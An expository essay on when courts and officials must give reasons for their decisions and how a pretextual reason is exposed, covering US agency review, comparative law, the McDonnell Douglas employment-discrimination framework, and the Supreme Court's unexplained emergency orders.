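In February 2025, US agencies dismissed thousands of recently hired employees with letters that gave poor performance as the reason. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, had supplied the template. William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, called the stated reason a sham and in March ordered six departments to reinstate people. The Supreme Court suspended that order in April because it doubted that the non-profit groups that brought the case had the right to sue. In September, Alsup ruled that the personnel office had acted unlawfully. He did not order reinstatement, but he required agencies to correct the employees' files and tell them in writing that they had not been dismissed for poor performance.

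In the same month, Allison Burroughs, a federal judge in Boston, considered the government's decision to cut off more than $2 billion in research funding to Harvard. The government said it was responding to antisemitism on campus. Burroughs found that it had used antisemitism as a smokescreen for an ideological attack on universities, and set the cuts aside. The government appealed in December 2025.

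### Reasons for voters as well as judges

In *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court*, the Harvard law professor Benjamin Eidelson (2021) argues that courts used to review agencies mainly to catch blunders, illegality and political meddling with expertise. In the DACA and census cases, he argues, Roberts deferred to the government on policy but tried to make sure that voters could hold it accountable for its choices. That would explain Roberts's hostility to reasons given late, contrived reasons and what Eidelson calls buck-passing. An example of buck-passing is the government's claim that the law forced it to end DACA, since voters can hardly punish a government for a choice it denies having made.

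Eidelson has a stake in this debate, having co-written a brief for some of the challengers. In *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents* (2020), Eidelson notes that Roberts's approach closely follows a theory from that brief. Other scholars think Roberts was mainly protecting the Court's reputation. Eidelson accepts that this is possible and that some objections to the accountability approach have "real force".

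Nielsen's memo poses a problem for the theory. The public had known the department's policy reasons for two years by the time the Court ruled, so it is unclear what voters would learn from hearing them again. Roberts answered that people should be able to respond to the government's reasons when it uses its power, before the argument has moved to the courts. Neither ruling contains evidence on whether voters do respond in this way.

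### The duty in Europe, England and Canada

In the EU, Article 41 of the Charter requires the administration to give reasons for its decisions. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires reasons for legal acts generally, including legislation, whereas the US Congress need not explain its statutes. EU courts treat missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural fault and consider separately whether the reasons are correct. Someone who suspects a pretext can allege "misuse of powers", but needs objective, relevant and consistent evidence that the institution acted mainly for a purpose other than the one it stated.

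English law has no general duty to give reasons, but judges impose one where fairness requires it. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to give reasons to prisoners serving mandatory life sentences when setting a longer minimum term than the judges had recommended. Without reasons, a prisoner had almost no way of telling whether the decision had gone wrong. In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), councillors had approved more than 500 homes in a protected landscape against the advice of their own planning officers. The UK Supreme Court held that the councillors owed the public an explanation and left the permission cancelled.

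The Supreme Court of Canada recognised a similar duty in *Baker* (1999). Mavis Baker, a Jamaican woman with four Canadian-born children, had asked to stay in Canada on humanitarian grounds. Officials refused without explanation. When Baker's lawyer asked for reasons, they sent an officer's internal notes, which complained about the number of her children and predicted that she would strain the welfare system. The Court treated the notes as the reasons for the decision and found that they would give a reasonable person the impression of bias. The refusal might well have survived if officials had sent a carefully written letter instead of the notes.

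In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada told judges to start with the reasons the official gave and not to replace bad reasons with their own, much as in *Chenery*. But Canadian judges may read those reasons in light of the whole record, and they need not send a case back when only one outcome is possible.

### How often a false reason passes

American agencies win most of the arbitrariness cases that reach the Supreme Court. *Thin Rationality Review* (Gersen and Vermeule 2016) counts 64 such challenges that the Court decided on the merits since the *State Farm* term. Agencies won all but five, or 92 percent. They still won about 88 percent when Gersen and Vermeule classified the doubtful cases in the way least favourable to their argument. Gersen and Vermeule consider *State Farm* an outlier and *Baltimore Gas*, from the same term, a better guide to what the Court does. In *Baltimore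 Gas*, the Court allowed nuclear regulators to assume that permanently stored waste would have no significant effect on the environment.

Gersen and Vermeule approve of this restraint. An agency short of time and information may have good reason not to compare every option, and experts may know things they cannot easily explain to a judge. If so, even an honest expert's stated reasons may poorly describe the reasons that led to the decision.

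However, the 92 percent figure does not show that review has little effect. The Supreme Court chooses its cases, and agencies seem to do somewhat worse in the D.C. Circuit, although Gersen and Vermeule call the data sketchy. Agencies also know that a court may read what they write, so some probably abandon decisions they can't defend, and a count of rulings omits those decisions.

No one can estimate from court rulings how many pretexts succeed, because a pretext that fits the evidence will normally survive review and the judge will record it as a reasonable explanation. The census case shows that a court can catch a false reason when it has the agency's internal files. Thomas wrote that the Supreme Court had never before held an agency's decision arbitrary because its rationale was pretextual. That may be because courts had not read such files, rather than because agencies had been honest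 since 1946.

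## How employment discrimination law tests an employer's stated reason

Judges who review an agency usually see only its official record, but a worker who sues an employer for discrimination can demand internal emails and personnel files and question managers under oath. Courts therefore often consider pretext in employment cases, though they rarely find it in agency cases. But the worker has to prove more than pretext, because an employer that lied about a dismissal has not necessarily broken the law. Most American employers may dismiss people for petty or foolish reasons, as long as the reason isn't a forbidden one, such as race, sex or religion.

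### One dismissal in three steps

The usual method comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), which Thomas (2025) recounts in *Hittle v. City of Stockton*. An aircraft company laid off Percy Green, a mechanic, who then joined civil rights protests against its employment practices. When he applied for a new opening, the company rejected him, citing his part in illegal demonstrations. Green said the real reason was his race. The Supreme Court gave the trial judge three steps for deciding who was right.

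In a hypothetical case, Ana Ortiz, a Latina dispatcher at a delivery firm, has two years of good reviews. The manager who hired her dismisses her and gives the job to a white applicant. Ortiz sues under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans discrimination at work.

Ortiz begins with a prima facie case, the facts that make discrimination a reasonable guess. She shows that she was qualified, that she lost the job, and that somebody outside her ethnic group got it. Judges then presume discrimination because such facts, if unexplained, probably mean discrimination, as the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) explains. This step is easy for most workers, but some courts used to require white or heterosexual workers to also produce evidence that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against a majority. A unanimous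 Supreme Court ended that practice in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (Jackson, 2025).

Under *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the firm must now produce evidence of a lawful reason for dismissing Ortiz, or she wins. The evidence must be specific enough for her to answer, but the firm doesn't have to persuade the court that the reason is the true one. It submits a time-clock log showing that Ortiz was late six times in two months, and a sworn statement from the manager that she was dismissed for this.

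At the third step, Ortiz can try to show that lateness was a pretext for discrimination. She usually has to do this before any trial, when the firm asks for summary judgment. The judge grants it, ending her case, if no reasonable jury could find for her.

Even if Ortiz reaches a jury and the jurors don't believe the story about lateness, she may still lose. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a halfway house had dismissed a Black supervisor, supposedly for breaking rules. The trial judge found that colleagues had got away with similar or worse violations, and that a superior had provoked the quarrel that led to the dismissal. But the judge thought the superior might have been acting out of personal dislike and ruled for the employer. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that disbelieving the employer's reason did not oblige the judge to find discrimination. Ortiz's jurors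 might likewise decide that the manager wanted the job for a nephew, which Title VII allows, even if the firm never gave that reason.

In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), the Supreme Court held that jurors who find that an employer lied about its reason may infer that it was covering up discrimination, because the employer knows its own reason best. They usually need no further proof beyond the prima facie case. Sanderson had fired Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, saying that he kept poor attendance records. Reeves offered evidence that the records were in order, and a jury found age discrimination. An appeals court overturned the verdict, but the Supreme Court restored it.

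In the earlier model of an official choosing whether to give a false reason, *Hicks* reduces *L*, the loss from getting caught, because an exposed lie makes the employer more likely to lose the case but doesn't guarantee it.

### Evidence that exposes a false reason

Comparators, colleagues in a similar position to the worker, are so useful because, as Schauer points out, a reason covers more people than the one who receives it. If six late arrivals justified dismissing Ortiz, they should count against every dispatcher. Suppose two white dispatchers were late nine and eleven times and the manager only warned them. Comparing them with Ortiz is about as close to a paired test as ordinary work allows. But real colleagues differ in many ways, and the firm will point out that one of the two had worked there for 20 years. Workers in small offices may have no comparator. In November 2026, according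 to Law360's *Justices Turn Away Mexican American Teacher's Bias Suit*, the Supreme Court left in place a ruling against a teacher who had not shown that teachers of other races received better treatment.

A changed explanation is suspicious because a manager who fired someone for lateness in March should still remember that reason in October. If the firm first told Ortiz that it was cutting her post, then hired a replacement and began to talk about lateness, jurors may suspect that it is hiding its real reason. Judges in agency cases disregard reasons given late, but jurors in employment cases hear both the old reason and the new one and can hold the change against the employer. The change is weaker evidence when the two explanations are compatible, as when a manager has several complaints and mentions a different one each time. A former DePaul University instructor argued that the university's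 inconsistent explanations entitled him to a trial, but he lost, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026 (Hoff, 2026, *Justices Won't Review Ex-DePaul Instructor's Race Bias Suit*).

An employer cannot have dismissed someone for a reason it learned only afterwards. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a newspaper dismissed an employee and discovered only during the lawsuit that she had copied confidential documents. The Supreme Court held that the newspaper could not defend the dismissal with misconduct it hadn't known about at the time, although that misconduct could reduce what it had to pay.

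If the firm's handbook requires two written warnings for lateness and Ortiz received none, the manager may have wanted to dismiss her sooner than the lateness rule allowed. This inference depends on whether the manager gives other late employees the required warnings, since many managers ignore the handbook for everyone.

Timing is most useful in retaliation cases, where workers say that an employer punished them for complaining. A shorter gap between complaint and dismissal makes another cause less likely, but one can still arise in the same few weeks. In the Fifth Circuit's *Holloway v. Procter & Gamble Manufacturing Company* (2026), Brandon Holloway said he had complained of race discrimination shortly before the company dismissed him in December 2022. The company had already caught him charging about $215 of personal petrol and food to a company card, though he said it had told him this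 was not grounds for dismissal. In November, at about the time of the alleged complaints, an internal audit also faulted him for going around the purchasing department, for the second time. The court held that timing alone could not show pretext.

Statistics can show a pattern that isn't visible in individual files. Suppose 30 Latino workers and 120 others at Ortiz's firm had been late at least six times last year, and the firm dismissed 6 of the 30 and 4 of the 120. That is 20 percent against about 3 percent, a gap that lateness alone doesn't explain. Ortiz could still have been one of the few whom the firm would have dismissed regardless of ethnicity. Few workers have enough colleagues in the same position for such a comparison.

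Workers usually combine these kinds of evidence. *Ismael v. Roundtree* (Tjoflat, 2025) concerns Ahmed Ismael, an Iraqi-born deputy sheriff in Georgia. He filed an internal complaint that a senior officer kept calling him a terrorist, which the officer admitted doing at least once. Eight days later, the sheriff's office dismissed Ismael for driving a patrol car to a neighbouring county to look for another job. Former colleagues swore that officers often used patrol cars for errands without punishment, and the sheriff could not identify anyone disciplined for it. Contrary to procedure, a superior drew up the termination report before anyone had interviewed Ismael about the alleged misconduct. Officials first insisted that he had been on duty, but one later conceded that he probably wasn't. A colonel said that an anonymous caller had reported the first trip, but phone records showed no such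 call in that period.

Ismael had driven the car there, as his employer said. But the evidence called into question whether the trip actually motivated the employer's decision, since other officers had apparently made similar trips without consequence. The trial judge nevertheless rejected most of this evidence because it did not prove the stated reason false.

### Honest mistakes, mixed motives and unnoticed bias

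If the time clock was faulty and Ortiz had always arrived on time, proving that would not be enough to show pretext under the honest-belief rule, because a manager who trusted the log was mistaken rather than dishonest. The rule follows from Title VII, which forbids discrimination but not error. However, it can also protect a manager who is quick to believe bad things about Ortiz and stops investigating as soon as the log seems to confirm them. Some courts, including the Sixth Circuit, therefore protect a belief only if the employer reasonably relied on specific facts it had at the time. Courts that require only an honest belief protect more foolish decisions, and perhaps more biased ones.

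The firm could also point out that the same manager had hired Ortiz. Many judges infer from this that the manager is unlikely to be prejudiced against Latinas, since a prejudiced manager wouldn't have hired her. The Fourth Circuit called this inference a strong one in *Proud v. Stone* (1991), about a 68-year-old accountant whom the same official hired and dismissed within months. The inference is less convincing when the job has changed since the hiring. A manager may be glad to have a Latina dispatcher but not want one as head of the depot, or may turn against a woman who has had a child. It also depends on managers knowing about their prejudice and acting on it consistently.

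A manager can also have both a lawful and an unlawful motive. Suppose Ortiz's manager was annoyed by her lateness and her accent, and the accent counted because of what it revealed about her origins. Since 1991, Title VII has allowed her to win by proving that national origin was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also contributed. If the firm proves that it would have dismissed her anyway, she gets no damages and no job back, though the court can still declare the firm at fault and award legal fees. Other claims, including retaliation claims, require the worker to show that the outcome would have been different without the unlawful motive. This is close to requiring proof that the motive was operative, but a decision can have several operative reasons. If the manager would have tolerated lateness from a white dispatcher, and would have kept Ortiz had she been punctual, then the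 dismissal depended on both her lateness and her national origin, and it is illegal even though the stated reason is true.

In *The Content of Our Categories* (1995), the law professor Linda Hamilton Krieger criticized the three steps for assuming that managers know why they acted and will either admit it or lie. She drew on cognitive psychology to argue that stereotypes influence what people notice, how they explain it and what they remember, long before they have a decision to make. Ortiz's manager might attribute a white dispatcher's lateness to traffic and hers to unreliability, and then remember only hers. By March the manager sincerely thinks of her as the one who is always late. She would have kept the job if her ethnicity had been different, so ethnicity was operative, but looking for a lie won't reveal this because the manager believes the stated reason.

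Comparators could still expose this kind of bias, because they reveal unequal treatment whatever the manager believed. The difficulty comes when a judge treats the third step as a test of the manager's sincerity. Krieger proposed that courts ask whether the worker's group membership affected the decision, without requiring that anyone intended it to. That would fit the statute's words "because of" quite well. It would also make employers liable for biases they might be unable to detect, on evidence that is rarely clear in a single case. Jurors have to guess how the decision would have gone if Ortiz had been white.

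### Whether to keep the framework

Judges have applied the three steps beyond Title VII, to claims about age, disability, family leave and housing. The Supreme Court also created a similar test for lawyers' removal of potential jurors. By 2019 more than 57,000 court opinions had cited the case, according to a count that a judge quotes in *Holloway*. Many of the judges who use the framework want courts to abandon it.

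Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, made the argument when the Court declined to hear *Hittle* in March 2025. Ronald Hittle, a devout Christian, was the fire chief of Stockton, California. A supervisor told him to attend leadership training, and he chose a religious programme. An outside investigator later listed his use of city time and a city vehicle "to attend a religious event" among his most serious misconduct, and the city dismissed him for the reasons in the investigator's report. The lower courts ruled for the city because Hittle had not shown that its reasons were a pretext. Thomas thought the evidence of religious bias was probably strong enough for a trial. If the stated reason was biased, whether the city had lied about its reason would have been irrelevant.

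Thomas's concurrence in *Ames* adds two objections. The first is that a worker at summary judgment normally needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find discrimination, but *Burdine* refers to proving pretext by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. A judge who applies that standard before trial requires too much of the worker at that stage. The second is that the framework's third step requires the worker to show that the employer's reasons "were not its true reasons", although a worker can win under Title VII even if the stated reason was partly true. Jackson's opinion in *Ames* assumed, without deciding, that the framework applies at summary judgment, so it left these objections unresolved.

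The framework's critics include conservatives, libertarians and liberals. Before joining the Supreme Court, Brett Kavanaugh called the first step "a largely unnecessary sideshow", and liberal judges have made similar complaints. On its page about Dr. Licinio, a former medical school dean, the libertarian legal group Pacific Legal Foundation calls the framework a judge-made barrier to discrimination claims. Conservatives who usually want judges to follow a statute's text are thus arguing for a rule that would help more workers reach a jury.

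The best argument for keeping the framework is that it makes the employer explain its decision. A dismissed worker often doesn't know the reason for the dismissal, but the employer does. Tjoflat compares the framework to an old rule about accidents, associated with an 1863 English case in which a barrel of flour fell out of a warehouse onto a passer-by. The victim could not know what had gone wrong upstairs, so the law presumed carelessness and left the warehouse owner to explain. Similarly, once a worker makes a prima facie case, an employer that stays silent risks losing. Once the employer has committed itself to a reason, the worker can check it against the files. Without the framework, workers could still question managers under oath and would probably hear a reason eventually, but they would lose the presumption, which matters most to people with little other evidence.

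A court can keep this benefit without requiring the employee to disprove the employer's reason, as the Eleventh Circuit did in *Ismael* in December 2025. It held that once the employer has given a reason, the judge must decide whether all the evidence together forms a "convincing mosaic" from which a jury could infer discrimination or retaliation. Evidence of pretext counts, but failure to prove pretext cannot by itself end the case. The court said that "convincing mosaic" is only a metaphor for the ordinary summary judgment standard. It sent Ismael's claim back to the trial judge without deciding whether the evidence was sufficient.

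The number of cases this will change is uncertain. Tjoflat concedes that the Eleventh Circuit had never published an opinion in which a worker failed to show pretext but still had enough evidence for a jury. He cites one unpublished example from 2023. Some judges may also have been reading "pretext" broadly enough to include everything Tjoflat wants them to consider.

Other courts have kept the three steps. In July 2026 the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear *Jiang v. City of Tulsa*. Hua Jiang, a middle-aged man from China, had applied to run a water-treatment plant in Tulsa. The advertisement required a degree, but the city hired a younger white applicant who had none. After Jiang complained, the city ran the competition again without the degree requirement and chose the same person, saying it wanted more leadership experience. A panel of judges had found no proof of pretext. Judge Eid dissented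 from the refusal to rehear the case, joined by two colleagues, and a fourth judge also voted to rehear it. Eid argued that both sides have usually produced evidence by the third step, so the only question left is whom to believe, which a jury should decide.

Taken literally, that would send to trial almost every case in which the employer gave a reason. *Holloway* shows why judges want some way to screen out weak cases. Holloway testified that "everything I have" on unequal treatment came from how he and others felt, and he had sought no evidence about how the company treated his colleagues. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled against him under the three steps, which it said its own precedent bound it to follow. He would very probably have lost under the ordinary standard too. Judge James Ho, joined by Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod, wrote the only separate opinion. Ho agreed with the result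 but called *McDonnell Douglas* wrong "in more ways than one" and said he hoped the court would reconsider it in a suitable case. The third judge did not join that opinion.

The Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to settle the matter. In January 2026 it turned down Licinio's petition (Gurrieri, 2026, *High Court Turns Down Chance To Review McDonnell Douglas*). In another petition, William Shelton asked the justices to overrule the 1973 decision or at least to say whether a worker must disprove the employer's reason (Barnes & Thornburg, *Potential Castaway Part 2*). In October the Court refused to revisit the framework in the case of a career counsellor whose employer helped veterans (Law360, *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*). A refusal sets no precedent. It takes four votes to hear a case, so a refusal shows only that fewer than four justices wanted to hear it.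 For now, a worker in Georgia can get to a jury without disproving the employer's reason, while one in Texas may not.

### How workers fare in court

Workers who take discrimination claims to a judgment usually lose. Kevin Clermont and Stewart Schwab, in *Employment Discrimination Plaintiffs in Federal Court* (2009), found that between 1979 and 2006 workers won 15 percent of such cases in federal court, while plaintiffs in other civil cases won 51 percent. Employers also did better on appeal, where they got trial losses reversed 41 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for workers.

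Weak claims alone do not easily explain the difference on appeal, because these workers had already convinced a judge or jury. Clermont and Schwab suspected that appeal judges were too ready to believe that trial courts favoured workers. The 15 percent figure is more ambiguous, because employers have a strong incentive to settle when the evidence of pretext is strong, which leaves judges with a disproportionate number of weaker claims.

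In *Individual Justice or Collective Legal Mobilization?* (2010), Laura Beth Nielsen, Robert Nelson and Ryon Lancaster followed a random sample of more than 1,600 federal employment discrimination cases filed between 1988 and 2003. Judges dismissed about 19 percent and granted the employer summary judgment in another 18 percent. About 58 percent settled. Only 6 percent reached trial, and workers won a third of those, or about 2 percent of all cases.

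Workers won about one in twenty of the roughly 43 percent of cases that a court decided. But if every settlement counts as a partial success, about 60 percent of workers got something. Neither figure measures how often employers told the truth, because a firm may pay a small sum to get rid of a groundless claim or a large sum to keep its emails out of court, and settlement terms are often secret.

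Both studies also end well before *Ames* and *Ismael*, and neither includes the much larger number of workers who never sue. Some of these workers accept the stated reason because it is true. Others can't find a lawyer, perhaps because their employer spent months documenting every late arrival before the dismissal. The figures also leave out workers who kept their jobs because a manager could not find a reason that a court would accept.

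## When judges must explain their rulings and when they do not

The duty to give reasons depends more on who decides, and at what point in the case, than on how much is at stake. A federal judge who hears a minor contract dispute alone must write findings, while a jury can convict someone of murder without explaining why. Jurors who decide that an employer lied about a dismissal do not have to explain their decision either, but under federal rules, a judge who ends the same case before trial should give reasons.

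### Which rulings come with reasons

A federal judge who tries a civil case without a jury must state the facts they found and the legal conclusions they drew from them. A judge who passes sentence must state reasons in open court, but the reasons can be brief. In *Chavez-Meza v. United States* (2018), a prisoner whose recommended sentencing range had fallen asked for 108 months and got 114. The judge used a printed form stating that the court had considered the request, and the Supreme Court held that this was enough in a case that simple. During a trial, judges rule on most objections to evidence by saying only "sustained" or "overruled".

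American jurors do not have to give reasons, and courts will rarely hear evidence about what jurors said to one another. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether a verdict without reasons can be fair. A Belgian jury had convicted Richard Taxquet of taking part in the murder of a politician. The jury answered yes or no to 32 questions about eight defendants, and only four of the questions concerned Taxquet. The court held that jurors need not give reasons, but that a defendant must be able to understand the verdict. Precise questions or the judge's directions can make that possible. The court found Taxquet's trial unfair because the four questions about him did not show which evidence had persuaded the jury.

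Belgium had already changed its law by then. After reaching a verdict, jurors now had to join the professional judges in writing down the main reasons for it. This could still affect the outcome, because the judges could send the case to a new jury if they unanimously concluded during the drafting that the jurors were plainly wrong.

Appeal judges usually write opinions, but some don't always have to. Rule 36 of the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, lets a panel uphold a decision with the single word "affirmed" if an opinion would have no value as precedent. Critics such as the law professor Dennis Crouch argue that this violates a statute requiring the court to issue an "opinion" in appeals from the patent office. The Supreme Court declined to hear that argument in 2025.

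Rule 36 covers only affirmances, so a panel that reverses must write an opinion. In the earlier model's terms, *c* is close to zero for affirming and substantial for reversing, which could tempt undecided judges to affirm. A large number of one-word affirmances doesn't prove that this happens, since many appeals are weak. Immigration appeals offer better evidence because the government expanded a similar practice there on a known date, so outcomes before and after can be compared.

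The lack of an opinion can cause problems in later cases. In *TecSec v. IBM* (2013), a trial judge had ruled against a patent owner on two grounds, and the Federal Circuit had affirmed under Rule 36. When the owner sued other companies, the court had to let it reargue one of those grounds because nobody could tell which ground the earlier panel had accepted.

### The Supreme Court's emergency orders

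A party that loses in a lower court can ask the Supreme Court for a stay, an order suspending the ruling while the appeal continues. The justices usually decide these applications without hearing argument and often without giving reasons. Critics call this the "shadow docket", while the Court's defenders prefer "interim docket".

The law professor Steve Vladeck, a leading critic, counted 140 rulings by the full Court on emergency applications in the term that began in October 2024, 31 of which granted relief (Vladeck 2026, *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*). The next term had 133 rulings and 21 grants. Five years earlier, a typical term had about 70 rulings and 8 to 10 grants. The news organisation ProPublica left out death penalty cases and repeat applications and still found 63 emergency orders in the 2024 term, compared with 56 signed decisions in argued cases. It could find a public record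 of only 17 percent of the justices' votes on such applications.

Much of the increase comes from the federal government. *Trump leans on SCOTUS shadow docket more than Biden, Obama and Bush* (Walker, 2026) reported that the second Trump administration had filed 41 applications by late September 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* counted 27 orders in the administration's cases over the year from January 2025, and the administration won 21 of them. That success rate alone doesn't show favouritism, since the government chooses which losses to take to the Court.

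In June 2025 the Supreme Court granted a stay, without an opinion, that let the government deport eight men to South Sudan. The same litigation returned in 2026, and on September 29 the Court suspended another ruling against such deportations and scheduled argument for December, again without explaining the stay (Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026). According to Vladeck, the justices had recently seemed more willing to explain such orders.

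Justice Brett Kavanaugh defended short orders at a judges' conference in July 2025. KRDO reported his warning that writing more risks a "lock-in effect", in which the Court puts a snap judgment in writing and then finds it hard to abandon. His argument relies on the same point about commitment that Schauer makes, and uses it to justify saying less. It assumes that written reasons constrain the people who sign them, even when the reasons are wrong.

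Justice Samuel Alito has put the responsibility for the growing number of emergency applications on the parties who file them. In an interview with Whitehurst (2026), in *Alito says Supreme Court can't stem emergency appeals*, he said the increase was not a good thing but that the Court could do little about it. The increase in filings explains why the Court has to rule on so many applications, but not why it grants some without a paragraph of explanation. Justice Elena Kagan objects more broadly that emergency relief does not emerge from the Court's "normal hallmarks of deliberation", as she wrote in a dissent quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Kagan Steps Up Criticism of Emergency Rulings in Trump Cases* (2025).

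In *The Interim Docket and the "Annie Hall" Problem* (2025), the law professor Dan Epps doubts that a duty to write opinions would change many results, if any. He suggests that many people who complain about missing explanations really object to the outcomes. One pair of rulings could suggest otherwise, though the justices were answering a different question each time. In February 2022 the Court let Alabama keep using a congressional map that a lower court had found to dilute Black votes, and Kavanaugh, who sided with Alabama, relied largely on the approaching election. In June 2023, after full argument, the Court ruled against the map by five votes to four, with Kavanaugh in the majority.

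### Following an order that has no reasons

Lower courts have to apply the Supreme Court's decisions to new cases, which is difficult when they don't know the reasons for those decisions. In May 2025, the Court let President Trump dismiss members of two independent agencies in a short order called *Wilcox*. Two months later, in *Trump v. Boyle*, it allowed similar dismissals at a third agency because *Wilcox* "squarely controlled" the case. The majority wrote that interim orders are not final rulings on the law but "inform" how courts should use their discretion "in like cases". Justice Kagan replied that *Wilcox* had contained only one sentence hinting at the legal merits and two about the balance of harms. She predicted that the Court would have two poorly reasoned orders to cite next time.

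The dispute sharpened in August 2025 with the Supreme Court's order in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Assn*. A trial judge had found, in a 103-page ruling, that the government cancelled medical research grants arbitrarily. The Court suspended the part of the ruling that restored the grants, relying on a brief April order that had sent claims about education grants to a different court. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, wrote that lower judges are "never free to defy" the Court and that the reasoning in an interim order binds them. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that "a half paragraph of reasoning" now governed hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the Court was weakening a statute meant to stop agencies from acting without reasons.

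The justices disagreed about what the April order covered. Roberts thought it did not apply to this case, while Gorsuch thought it plainly did. Barrett, who cast the deciding vote, applied it to the cancelled grants but not to the policy behind them. Given that disagreement, it is hard to call a trial judge defiant for misjudging the order's scope.

Gorsuch's argument also applies only where the Court has given some reasoning that can bind. In June 2025 the Court suspended an injunction that limited access to Social Security data by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The Court listed the four factors that govern a stay and concluded that they favoured one, without applying them. The government had offered three different legal grounds: that the challengers had no right to sue, that there was no final agency action to review, and that the access was lawful.

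In April 2026, the Fourth Circuit (2026), sitting with all its active judges, cancelled the injunction, but the judges disagreed about how far the justices' stay bound them. Vladeck sets out the opinions in *220. Ideology and Shadow Docket Precedent*. Six judges held that interim orders bind lower courts in similar cases while litigation is at a preliminary stage. Judge James Wynn, in dissent, accepted that the stay bound the court as to its result, but thought that without reasoning "its reach extends no further". The majority found that the challengers had a right to sue. If the justices granted the stay because they thought otherwise, the Fourth Circuit contradicted them, but nobody can tell because the justices gave no reasons. The patent judges had the same problem in *TecSec*.

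Another dissenter, Judge Robert King, pointed out that the government had since corrected false statements in the evidence the justices relied on. If the justices had given reasons, judges could also have checked whether the stay depended on any of those statements. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson thought the dissents came close to defiance. He argued that a stay, used sparingly, keeps the law reasonably uniform while judges in different courts reach conflicting results.

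All six dissenters were Democratic appointees, and the six judges who criticised them were Republican appointees. Opinion outside that courtroom is less divided. Judge Neomi Rao, a Trump appointee, said the justices would get better compliance if they said "a little bit more" (Bloomberg Government, *Judges Say Justices Need to Give More Emergency Docket Guidance*, 2025). Elizabeth Prelogar, who represented the Biden administration before the Court, considers orders with even minimal reasoning to be precedent (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Solicitors General Parse Recent Emergency Rulings' Value*, 2025).

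*256. So Unexplained* (Vladeck, 2026) summarises a 2021 speech in which Alito argued that short orders do little wider harm because they set no precedent. That defence is much weaker after *Boyle*. If the Court leaves an order unexplained to keep its options open, it is harder to justify expecting other judges to follow that order in new cases, and vice versa.

### Opinions that "won't write"

Kavanaugh worries that writing will make judges stick to a hasty view, but many appeal judges report that it has made them abandon one. Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court called writing "thinking at its hardest". Frank Coffin, a federal appeals judge, described in *The Ways of a Judge* (1980) how a judge can be halfway through an opinion that the whole panel has agreed on and then realise that it "won't write".

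The best-documented example is *Lee v. Weisman* (1992), about prayers led by clergy at a public school graduation. The justices first voted 5–4 to allow the prayers, and Justice Anthony Kennedy began writing the majority opinion. Some months later, he wrote to Justice Harry Blackmun that "my draft looked quite wrong". Kennedy changed sides, and the Court ruled 5–4 against the prayers. His note is better evidence than a memoir because he wrote it at the time and his switch decided the case. But he had had months to reconsider, and might have changed sides without drafting anything.

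Such stories can't establish how often writing corrects a mistake, because a judge notices when a draft fails but has no reason to notice a mistaken vote that was easy to defend in writing. Suppose a judge writes 800 opinions in a career, starts on the wrong side in 80 of them, and can't write a workable opinion for that side in 10 of those 80. The judge will remember the 10 mistakes that writing corrected, while the other 70 will seem like ordinary cases.

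Records of the justices' private votes give a rough idea of how often they change their minds. The political scientists Forrest Maltzman and Paul Wahlbeck found in 1996 that justices under Chief Justice Warren Burger switched between 7 and 8 percent of their votes between the first discussion of a case and the decision. The effort of writing can explain only some of those switches, since in a given case most justices are reading a colleague's draft. Justices who had been outvoted were also more likely to switch, and some may have done so only to avoid a pointless dissent.

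Writing may also change a ruling for the worse. *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (2008), by the law professor Chad Oldfather, draws on experiments in which people who described a face in words were then less able to recognise it. If judging a witness or weighing many small factors is partly like recognising a face, a judge could drop a sound impression because it is hard to put into words and adopt a worse view that is easier to explain. Law clerks now write many first drafts, and a clerk whose job is to support the judge's vote may find an argument where the judge would have given up. Experiments on judges are a better way to learn how often drafting changes a ruling.

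### Whether judges must believe their reasons

Difficulty in justifying a ruling on paper can stop a judge only if the judge refuses to sign an argument they don't believe. David Shapiro made this point more broadly in *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987), calling candour the "sine qua non of all other restraints on abuse of judicial power". A precedent can hardly restrain a judge who is willing to misstate what they think of it. Shapiro allowed for rare exceptions, much as most people do for lying. Elster's theory of hypocrisy suggests that Shapiro somewhat overstates the case, because an insincere judge still has to persuade colleagues and readers, although such a judge has more arguments to choose from than a sincere one.

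In *Judicial Sincerity* (2008), Micah Schwartzman distinguishes sincerity from full disclosure. A sincere judge gives reasons they think are legally good enough to justify the ruling, but may keep other thoughts private. On this view, a trial judge can sincerely rely on a binding precedent they consider foolish, because they believe it settles the case. Schwartzman thinks courts owe the people who lose a justification that the court itself accepts, because courts use force against them.

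Mathilde Cohen, in *Sincerity and Reason-Giving* (2010), argues that officials may sometimes give reasons they do not believe. The temptation to do so is strongest on courts with several judges. Suppose one judge thinks a contract is void because of fraud, a second thinks it is void because nobody signed it, and a third thinks it is valid. If the first judge joins an opinion based on the missing signature despite doubting that ground, the court has a majority for one clear rule. If the first judge writes separately, the contract is still void, but later courts have to work out which rule the case established. The drawback of joining is that the losing party might spend an appeal attacking a ground that only one judge believed.

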